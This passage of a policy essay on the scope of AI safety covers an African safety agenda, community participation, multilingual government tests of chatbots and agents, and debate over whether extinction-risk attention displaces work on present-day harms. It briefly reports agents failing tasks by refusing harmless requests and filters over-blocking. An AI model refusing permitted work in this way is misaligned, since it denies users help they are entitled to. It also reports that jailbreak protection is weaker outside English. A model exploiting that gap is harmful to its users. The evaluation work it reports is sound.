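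They leave the objection about markets largely unanswered. A reasonable answer is that new industries may employ the next generation without helping a 55-year-old illustrator now, which is why they recommend unemployment insurance and retraining. But these are established economic policies, and an AI safety researcher would have little to add to their design. The reply that this is a matter for labour law is therefore stronger for displaced workers than it was for data labelling. An employer who replaces staff with software usually intends to, and the software may work exactly as its developers hoped.

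## Affected communities and regions outside the West

Unlike data workers, who can complain to an employer, members of an affected community may have no dealings with an AI company. Many of them also live far from the universities and laboratories where researchers write lists of AI safety problems.

Two kinds of evidence help show what the lists miss about these people. Researchers outside the usual author groups have published their own accounts of what AI safety should cover. Government institutes have also tested whether existing safeguards work in languages other than English, and these tests can show a safeguard failing to do something the list writers already wanted it to do.

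### An African agenda

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Segun, Adams and colleagues describe the risks they see for the continent and propose a five-point plan. They took their three headings from the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk (harm from AI's wider effects on society). The committee behind the first Singapore document also started from that report in 2025, so comparing the two documents shows how two groups of experts used the same material.

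| Risk described by Segun and colleagues | Treatment in the Singapore Consensus, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes and false stories that distort elections or inflame ethnic conflict | Deepfakes, misinformation and polarisation are effects to measure |
| Governments using facial recognition against opponents | Privacy is an effect to measure, but the focus is on general-purpose AI |
| Dependence on American and Chinese companies | Market concentration is an effect to measure |
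| Models that work badly because they learned from Western data | Inequality is an effect to measure, and languages get a mention |
| Loss of outsourced and entry-level jobs | Labour is an effect to measure |
| Electricity, water and electronic waste | Not listed |
| Too little computing power to develop or test models | The global divide in AI research is not among the effects to measure |

Most of the African priorities have some counterpart in the Singapore document. The two groups differ more over what to do about each harm. In Uganda, police said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists who distrusted the government's human-rights record objected to the cameras. Measuring the resulting loss of privacy would give those activists useful evidence, but no way to have the cameras removed. Segun and colleagues are willing to rule out some systems.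 They advise against using AI to predict crime or creditworthiness, even when trained on local data, because they think such predictions are too difficult for AI to make well.

The two groups can also mean different things by the same words, so comparing only their headings would overstate how much they agree. Segun and colleagues use the heading "militarization, abuse and loss of control" for examples that include armed groups that attack military bases in Nigeria and Mali and might capture AI-enabled weapons, and private military contractors that use AI without oversight. In the debate about catastrophic risk, loss of control usually means that people can no longer control the AI system itself.

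The last row of the table is less obviously about safety. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. Segun and colleagues argue that this shortage makes it hard for African groups to run automated tests of the most advanced models, a large part of the work of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test such models). If they are right, the shortage helps explain why some failures go unnoticed, and any account of how to evaluate models should include it. But a group that tests a company's model over the internet uses the company's computers, so money and permission may matter more than hardware.

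The strength of their evidence varies. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments on its own posts and try to influence Ghana's presidential election. The company could see how people were using its model, so this is good evidence of the attempt, but not that it changed any votes. The evidence on water is more indirect. Segun and colleagues report that American data centres directly consumed 21.2 billion litres in 2014 and 66 billion in 2023, and that nearly 230 million Africans face water scarcity. Because Africa has so few data centres, this is a warning about what might happen if companies build more there. Segun and colleagues also estimate that the Agbogbloshie landfill in Accra receives 15,000 tons of electronic waste, but they do not say how much of it comes from AI hardware.

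The five-point plan calls for policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum under the African Union. Only the early-warning system and its benchmarks are clearly projects for machine-learning researchers, so the Singapore committee could have agreed with every point and still added little to a list limited to technical research. The absence of environmental harms from that list reflects a difference in definition, since Segun and colleagues explicitly include threats to the environment in AI safety.

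### Whom the experts represent

The African agenda has 25 authors, who work mainly at universities and policy institutes. They describe themselves as researchers and practitioners from Africa, but that doesn't mean they speak for the people most exposed to the risks they list. Readers learn about the Ugandan activists and the waste recyclers in Accra through published reports.

One of the agenda's main findings comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which five of the agenda's authors helped to write. The index found no activity on safety, accuracy and reliability in 30 of the 41 African countries it covered. Kenya was the only one of the 41 with evidence of government frameworks, government action and work outside government. The index is useful for showing where officials and others have started to act, but it does not measure how much harm people suffer. A country with a detailed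 AI strategy could still treat its citizens badly.

Regional experts can notice problems that outsiders would miss. Segun and colleagues warn that companies may support only the African languages that bring in money, which could create a new ranking among the continent's languages. A speaker of a smaller language could then have to use a neighbour's language to get a service that others get in their own. Outsiders may miss this because a foreign company that adds Kiswahili or Hausa to its chatbot can seem to be including Africans.

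An African agenda cannot represent the views of people in India, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Segun and colleagues treat Africa as distinct from other marginalised regions because of its colonial history and its position between competing powers. That history helps explain why they focus so much on foreign ownership of data centres.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* says that the communities most affected by AI harms have too few ways to take part in safety work. The paper came out of the Columbia Convening, which brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024, after six weeks of preparation. The convening's conclusions contributed to the French government's AI summit three months later. Its five research priorities include participation and broader classifications of harm, alongside more familiar subjects such as content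 filters and safeguards for AI agents.

Some argue that open models make participation easier. If a developer publishes a model and its safety tools, a hospital or charity elsewhere can inspect and adapt them to local needs without waiting for the developer. Openness also lets others remove the safeguards, which is one reason the 2026 Singapore guide for policymakers treats freely downloadable models as an area of risk.

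The participants came from universities, civil society, government and companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. Deborah Raji and Heidy Khlaaf, two of the critics discussed earlier, co-wrote the document. Mozilla and Columbia University, which paid for the meeting, had coordinated a public letter in 2023 that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The document therefore reflects the views of experts who mostly favour open AI. They argue for involving affected communities, but their own meeting in San Francisco was made up of specialists.

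### What taking part could mean

In *Rethinking AI Safety* (2025), Becerra Sandoval and Jing compare AI with cars using three examples from the history of roads: the Pan-American Highway, the Green Book for Black motorists, and the Virgin of Carmen, the patron saint of transport workers. Such comparisons usually mention seat belts, crash tests and traffic law. Becerra Sandoval and Jing argue that safety is something people feel and practise as well as a property of a machine, and that it depends on social and political conditions.

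The clearest example is the Green Book, a guide for Black travellers. Hays, Hartman and Jackson date its first edition to 1936 in *Green Book exhibit showcases history, struggles and triumphs of Black travel*. According to *Dark travel*, ordinary American road maps did not show where Black people could safely or legally drive, sleep or buy petrol. A manufacturer could have built a car with perfect brakes without knowing any of this, but Black motorists needed to know it before every long journey.

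People affected by AI can notice errors that engineers miss. The Columbia participants describe medical transcription tools that added racial comments, violent language and imaginary treatments to patients' records. An engineer who looks only at the written record may not notice that a plausible treatment was invented, but the patient was in the room and can say that the doctor never mentioned it.

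Some communities have also built tools for themselves. Segun and colleagues mention HerSafeSpace in Nigeria, Zuzi in South Africa and Ame in Botswana, which women developed to support survivors of gender-based violence and help prevent it. But community tools can leave people in danger to protect themselves. The Green Book, for example, helped its readers avoid hostile towns without making those towns less hostile. Becerra Sandoval and Jing propose community tools for cases where changes to the system have proved insufficient, so their argument does not excuse a company from fixing its product.

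Affected communities could help shape a problem list before anyone drafts it. The organisers could pay a tenants' association or a patients' group to describe how AI systems have failed its members, and ask researchers to turn those failures into research questions. The group could then check whether the questions still matched the problems it described. The organisers could also publish the suggestions they rejected and explain why.

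Community groups have already tried something similar with individual systems. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, discuss a community-based assessment of how a computer-vision pilot in San José, California, might affect people. A front-page newspaper article drew public attention to the pilot while the assessment was still under way. Young and Kneese ask what such assessments require, who should pay for them, and how an organisation responds to the results. The last question is the hardest, because the city can ignore residents even after they have done all this work.

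A large funder could afford to consult affected communities on a problem list, although cost is a common objection. If 200 people from several communities each spent 20 hours on it at €35 an hour, the rate that the Data Workers' Inquiry paid, their fees would come to €140,000, plus the cost of interpreters and travel. By comparison, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on safety research in the programme described earlier. Consulting people about every new model in every country would cost far more than consulting them on a problem list.

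Deciding who should take part is harder. The leaders of a tenants' association may disagree with most tenants, and people who are frightened of their landlord may not join. Choosing residents at random would avoid relying on leaders, but many of those chosen would know nothing about the system. For extinction, the affected community is everyone alive and perhaps people not yet born, so advice to consult those affected hardly narrows the choice. Participation is most useful when a harm falls on a group that can be identified and consulted.

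A list that covers both technical problems and problems with how AI is used needs knowledge from both researchers and residents. Some researchers would object that residents lack the expertise to judge technical work. The British government's AI taskforce, for example, wrote that "technical evaluations are critical" and that it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute accepts that the government needs such experts but questions whether technical expertise alone leads to safety. The objection is right about some questions, such as whether a test can detect a deceptive model, and people's sense of safety can be wrong, as when a driver trusts a patron saint and neglects the brakes. But expertise in machine learning gives researchers no special insight into how a landlord uses a tenant's screening score.

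### Safeguards in ten languages

Multilingual tests avoid part of the dispute about definitions because they apply the safety rules that developers already use. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest official example, which involved AI safety institutes and other government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain.

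Researchers tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations. People then judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning relevant to the prompt and unlikely to enable harm.

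In the published results, the models are labelled A and B, with no indication of which is which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Scores in most other languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Scores were also lower in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, although developers have plenty of text in both.

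Some gaps are larger than these averages show. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the five areas, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same type of harm, so a Kenyan school or clinic's choice of model could greatly change its users' exposure.

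English did not always score highest. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B, so model developers can't treat English as a perfect standard for other languages.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Vij and colleagues ran the test only once in each language, most languages had few human judges, and some languages had only part of the test. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) announced the exercise in February 2025, and both models are from 2024. The test is good evidence that safety in English does not guarantee safety in other languages, but it can't show how large the gap is in the models people use today.

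The exercise also shows that testing AI in a language is different from consulting the communities that speak it. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the replies by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to describe misuse became invalid under Canadian law. The exercise included Telugu and Farsi, but India and Iran were not among the participating governments. Fluent speakers elsewhere can judge whether a reply makes sense and whether it gives harmful instructions, but they may know less about which requests would be dangerous in Hyderabad or Tehran.

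### Agents and automatic judges

The same network later tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 simulated tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. This test added Hindi to the languages used in the earlier one and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, which Segun and colleagues also name as threats to Africa's mobile-money users. Stephanie Kasaon, who co-wrote the African agenda, contributed to both international tests.

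The two agents passed far fewer tasks than the chatbots did. The larger one passed between about 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, with an average of 23%. An agent could fail a task without causing harm, by refusing a harmless request or using its tools incorrectly.

English had a pass rate of about 40% across the two agents, compared with an average of about 35% for all languages. That lead amounts to roughly eight tasks out of 156. It came from the larger agent alone, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent order among the languages. Mistakes in translating the tools also caused some failures. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that agents are generally safer in English, and both agents were unreliable in every language.

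*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates from July 2025, so these agents are not recent either. Newer agents may complete more tasks, which would improve the results on harmless requests but could also let them carry out frauds that earlier agents failed to complete.

Both exercises found a problem with having one AI model judge another's replies, the method developers would most like to use for testing many languages. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) explains that the method is appealing because human judging is slow and expensive, and native speakers of some languages are hard to find. As a result, nobody knew how well models performed in most of the world's languages.

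In the chatbot test, the automatic judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. Most often, they disagreed when a model began with a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway, because the judge often counted the warning as sufficient. In the agent test, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language, and was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

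An automatic judge that misses many harmful replies in one language can make a model look safer in that language than it is. Suppose 25% of a model's replies are harmful in both English and Telugu, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies in English but only half in Telugu. The developer would record a failure rate of 22.5% for English and 12.5% for Telugu, and might spend its money on improving English. Judges can also err by being too strict, and in the agent test both judges were stricter than people for Mandarin Chinese.

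### Safety measures that burden some speakers

A safeguard can also fail people by blocking too much. Segun and colleagues cite a report that Meta's moderation system wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020, which presumably means 77% of the posts it flagged, not of all posts. Meta's moderation also missed some hate speech and violent content during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Making the filter stricter or more lenient everywhere would have worsened one of these problems.

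The multilingual tests show less about excessive blocking. For each type of harm, Vij and colleagues judged a reply mainly by whether it encouraged or enabled that harm. A model that refused a harmless question in Kiswahili could still do well by that standard. They did record refusals separately and found that most came with reasons or a lawful alternative, although the explanations were worse in Farsi than in English.

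Dialect speakers can face the same problem within one language, as when filters wrongly flag African American English as abuse. Both international tests treated English as a single language, so neither can be used to tell whether a safeguard treats that dialect fairly.

Dialect prejudice can also affect decisions that don't involve a filter. Silva and Oduro cite a 2024 *Nature* study in which Hofmann and colleagues examined what they called covert racism in language models. Hofmann's team gave models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgements about the speakers, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death in hypothetical trials.

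In the study, safety training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable, but the prejudice against the dialect remained. A developer who tested a model only by asking it about Black people could therefore conclude that the training had worked, even though an employer using the same model to assess written job applications could still reject people because of how they wrote.

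The hypothetical trials do not show that any court has used a model in this way, and GPT-4 was the newest model in the study. The study's method is still useful with later models. A tester can change a message's dialect but not its meaning and see whether the model's judgement changes. The result does not depend on how the model answers direct questions about race.

### Whether a weak language is an omission

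A safeguard that works in English but fails in Korean causes unintended harm through a technical fault, so the failure falls within the definitions of both the 2016 and 2024 lists. It can matter even to someone who cares only about catastrophes, because dangerous help that a model gives in one language may harm people who don't speak it.

A model that learned its safe behaviour mostly from English and then has to answer in Telugu faces distributional shift. The 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues includes that problem but not this example. The 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues has no entry for languages either, although its robustness research could include them.

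Critics have less reason to accuse the newer lists of leaving languages out. Anwar and colleagues gave the subject a heading in 2024, and the 2026 Singapore document calls for safety benchmarks in many languages. But a list that recommends filters or protection against jailbreaking without addressing which languages they work in omits something by its own standard, because those measures are meant to prevent harm and may not do so for many users.

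A multilingual benchmark can still miss the harm if researchers only translate English questions. Vij and colleagues found that names, places and literary references often need to change as well, and recommend adapting prompts to each culture. To do this, list writers need help from people who know what a dangerous request looks like where the language is spoken. Consulting them would make the measurements more accurate, which is a reason to do it even for list writers who see no separate duty to.

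## Whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces work on present-day harms

Critics say narrow safety lists do damage by shaping attention, funding and policy. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". This is a claim about cause and effect, so no definition of safety can settle it. Whether a list draws money away from fairness research is a separate question from whether its scope is reasonable.

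### What would count as displacement

Attention to catastrophic risk displaces work on present-day harms if people do less of that work than they would have done without that attention. Suppose foundations give $100 million to AI ethics research one year and $120 million the next. If they would have given $150 million without the attention to catastrophic risk, that attention has displaced $30 million even though funding rose. A fall in funding would not prove displacement either, because donors might have lost interest anyway.

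A problem list could displace work on present-day harms only if funders or officials took their priorities from it and moved money or time from that work to catastrophic risk. Researchers could look for this influence by comparing grants for similar topics. The 2024 list had a heading for bias but none for AI's environmental impact. If lists influence funding, grants for research on bias in language models should have grown faster after 2024 than grants for research on the models' electricity use. Funders' records of rejected proposals would be more direct evidence. Most of the available evidence concerns publicity about extinction rather than the lists, so it tests the critics' claim only indirectly.

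Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives a reason to expect displacement. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about what deserves it. But this does not show what would be displaced. A news story about extinction might replace one about biased hiring software or one about football, or it might get readers interested in AI and lead them to read about hiring too. The article's main concern was for problems outside AI, such as climate change and nuclear war.

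In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues break the critics' argument into separate claims. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. This is a fair objection to critics who have assumed a causal link, although it does not rule one out. They add that more investment could also pay for work on current problems. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

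### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about extinction makes people worry less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

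Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

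The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses in the study. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

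| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large would the impact be? | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
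| How large would the impact be? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception, a fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study could have missed a fall of about 0.2 points, but probably not one of 0.42. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, which show no consistent distraction but do not rule out a small one.

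Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. This suggests that extinction stories are not crowding out other worries among the general public.

These results don't settle what happens to research budgets. Survey participants can rate both kinds of harm as serious without having to choose between them, as a funder with limited money must. Funders may also spend years among colleagues who all discuss the same few risks, whereas participants read five headlines once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

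More recently, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, tested which messages get the public involved in AI governance. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting engagement and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This does not replicate Hoes and Gilardi's work, since a message can fail to engage people without distracting them from anything. But if Trippenbach and colleagues are right, campaigners who talk mostly about extinction are unlikely to draw public attention away from present-day harms.

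### Signs of attention in 2023

The most detailed attempt to check the claim without an experiment is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) covers what happened after existential risk ("x-risk") became a major news story in spring 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He examined five kinds of evidence and considered none of them conclusive alone.

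**Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights, privacy and deepfakes that year. At the British AI Safety Summit, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald accepts this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers defended the focus on grounds of specialisation, saying that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

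Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches for a subject usually vary), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates are correct only if nothing besides general interest in AI affected searches for both existential risk and the other subjects. Grunewald says this assumption is false, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

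Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers at least as fast after the spring of 2023 as before. This may be partly because journalists writing about extinction often wanted someone who disagreed. This coverage helped make the critics better known, but an interview about why extinction is unlikely leaves less time to discuss a biased benefits system.

The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The foundation's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. One foundation made these grants to two organizations, and foundations can take many months to change course, so the grants rule out only a sudden collapse in funding for work on present-day harms.

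Some people compare AI risk to climate change and argue that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald is not convinced, because few environmentalists care only about immediate damage, and those few do sometimes complain that climate change distracts from it. He also discusses air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. According to a specialist he cites, rich countries turned to climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Attention to a distant danger therefore doesn't have to displace work on a current one, but the history of air pollution can't prove that this holds for AI.

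Grunewald concludes that the dispute over distraction is unimportant, since people who agreed about the size of the risks would have nothing left to argue about. This goes too far, because two officials could agree that both risks are large and still need to know whether a new programme on one would take staff from the other.

### Money for safety and ethics since then

The funding platform Manifund gives later figures for money reserved for catastrophic risk in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its 2025 estimates add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million. That $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which may not concern AI. Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that it may count some money twice.

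In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation announced that ten foundations would put $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year on average, into Humanity AI, a programme that funds ethics research and related work. In May 2026 the foundation reported $18 million in first grants, for work such as public education, journalism and helping communities shape AI standards. Humanity AI is only one source of money for ethics, and it also covers the arts and education, so the two sets of figures do not give a reliable ratio. They do make it hard to argue that funding for work on present-day harms has disappeared.

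Displacement also depends on what donors would have done otherwise. Much of the safety money comes from a few technology fortunes, including those of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and its leaders compare AI grants with grants for other causes, such as preventing malaria. If they spent less on AI safety, the money might well go to mosquito nets instead of research on discrimination. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have separate funds and decide how to spend them for their own reasons.

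The boundary still affects applicants. In September 2026 Coefficient invited people to start new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who wanted to start a group to protect data workers would have to find funding elsewhere. That person has lost an opportunity only if the money would have been available under a broader definition of safety.

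Displacement is more likely where both kinds of work depend on the same limited resource, such as a government institute's staff, a minister's time or the next group of doctoral students. Counts of published papers are a poor way to detect displacement, because the number of ethics papers can grow even while the number of safety papers grows rapidly.

### How the British institute dropped bias

The clearest case of a public body giving up work on a present-day harm comes from Britain. When the UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early tests: misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included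 privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In 2024 the institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true only if the institute had never put much effort into bias, despite the 2023 plans.

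Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. If those programmes received the staff and money that the institute would have spent on bias, the work was moved rather than displaced, but the letter includes no figures. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, doubted that there was a plan. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain.

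Three explanations for the change are plausible, and they may all be partly right.

A change in politics best explains the timing. The announcement came days after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, saw the new name as part of an effort to align with President Trump, whose administration opposed diversity programmes. The British government did not give this as a reason, so the explanation is inferred from the timing and the two governments' similar language.

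Security priorities explain what the institute kept. Kyle cited a clear rise over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. People who doubted predictions of extinction had also asked for such priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords report that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The near-term dangers the report named were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation. A government that followed this advice could have produced a list much like Kyle's.

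The case against safety advocates is weaker. Ministers included bias in 2023, when fear of extinction was at its height in British politics, and removed it when governments were turning away from the word "safety". But Kyle's letter kept possible danger from the models themselves on the agenda, although Meyer had thought the institute was dropping it. Kyle justified the new focus by referring to "the most serious risks", and several problem lists use the same kind of ranking to put discrimination below catastrophe. Safety advocates may therefore have made bias easier to drop, without asking anyone to drop it.

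Some critics on the ethics side did not blame people who worry about extinction. In a statement for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf (2025) instead criticised the partnership with the defence ministry and warned that superficial checks could clear unsafe systems for military use. She asked for evaluation independent of industry.

### Laws that cover both kinds of harm

The European Union's AI Act is evidence against a simple trade-off between work on catastrophic risk and work on present-day harms. The first draft, in 2021, had rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. During later negotiations, lawmakers kept the rules on hiring and credit and added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, including a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The International AI Safety Report covers bias and labour markets as well as loss of control.

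Rules that cover both present-day harms and catastrophic risks may not be enforced equally, because a regulator with few inspectors may start with the rules on powerful models. They may not last either. Biden's executive order also covered both kinds of harm, and Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office. Researchers on both sides lost something, and less emphasis on extinction in 2023 would probably not have saved the order's civil rights provisions.

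### The claim in the other direction

Some people who fear extinction say that present-day harms are the distraction. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a post on a forum for safety researchers, argues that attention is limited, that extinction would affect everyone, and that laws already exist for current harms but hardly any for extinction. The first point, which Noema also makes, is weak in both cases because a limit on the total attention paid to AI ethics and AI safety does not mean that one takes attention from the other. The point about laws overlooks people whom existing laws do not reach, such as data workers on foreign platforms.

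Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help test this claim, because one group read only about immediate harms. However, they focus on the effect of the extinction headlines and do not report comparable estimates of whether stories about bias made people less worried about catastrophe.

The funding figures offer little support for the claim that ethics criticism reduces funding for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money, recorded $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million for AI safety and resilience in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Its programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as biological and cyber risks, so some of that money may go to addressing harms that are already happening. Nobody can observe how much these donors would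 have given if ethics researchers had said less.

The British case does not support the converse claim either, that attention to present-day harms displaces work on catastrophic risk, because the institute stopped working on bias and kept studying extreme risks. The 2026 Singapore guide for policymakers might be a better example, since its areas on child safety and mental health could compete with loss of control for an official's time. But the guide also has an area on loss of control, and it contains no advice on how officials should divide their budgets.

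Work on one kind of harm can also help with the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Kasirzadeh does, that damage from today's systems could add to existential risk. Outside audits and legal liability could be useful against both a discriminatory hiring model and a model that helps to make weapons. The two would still compete for auditors' time, because checking whether a model can design a virus is different work from comparing how it treats job applicants.
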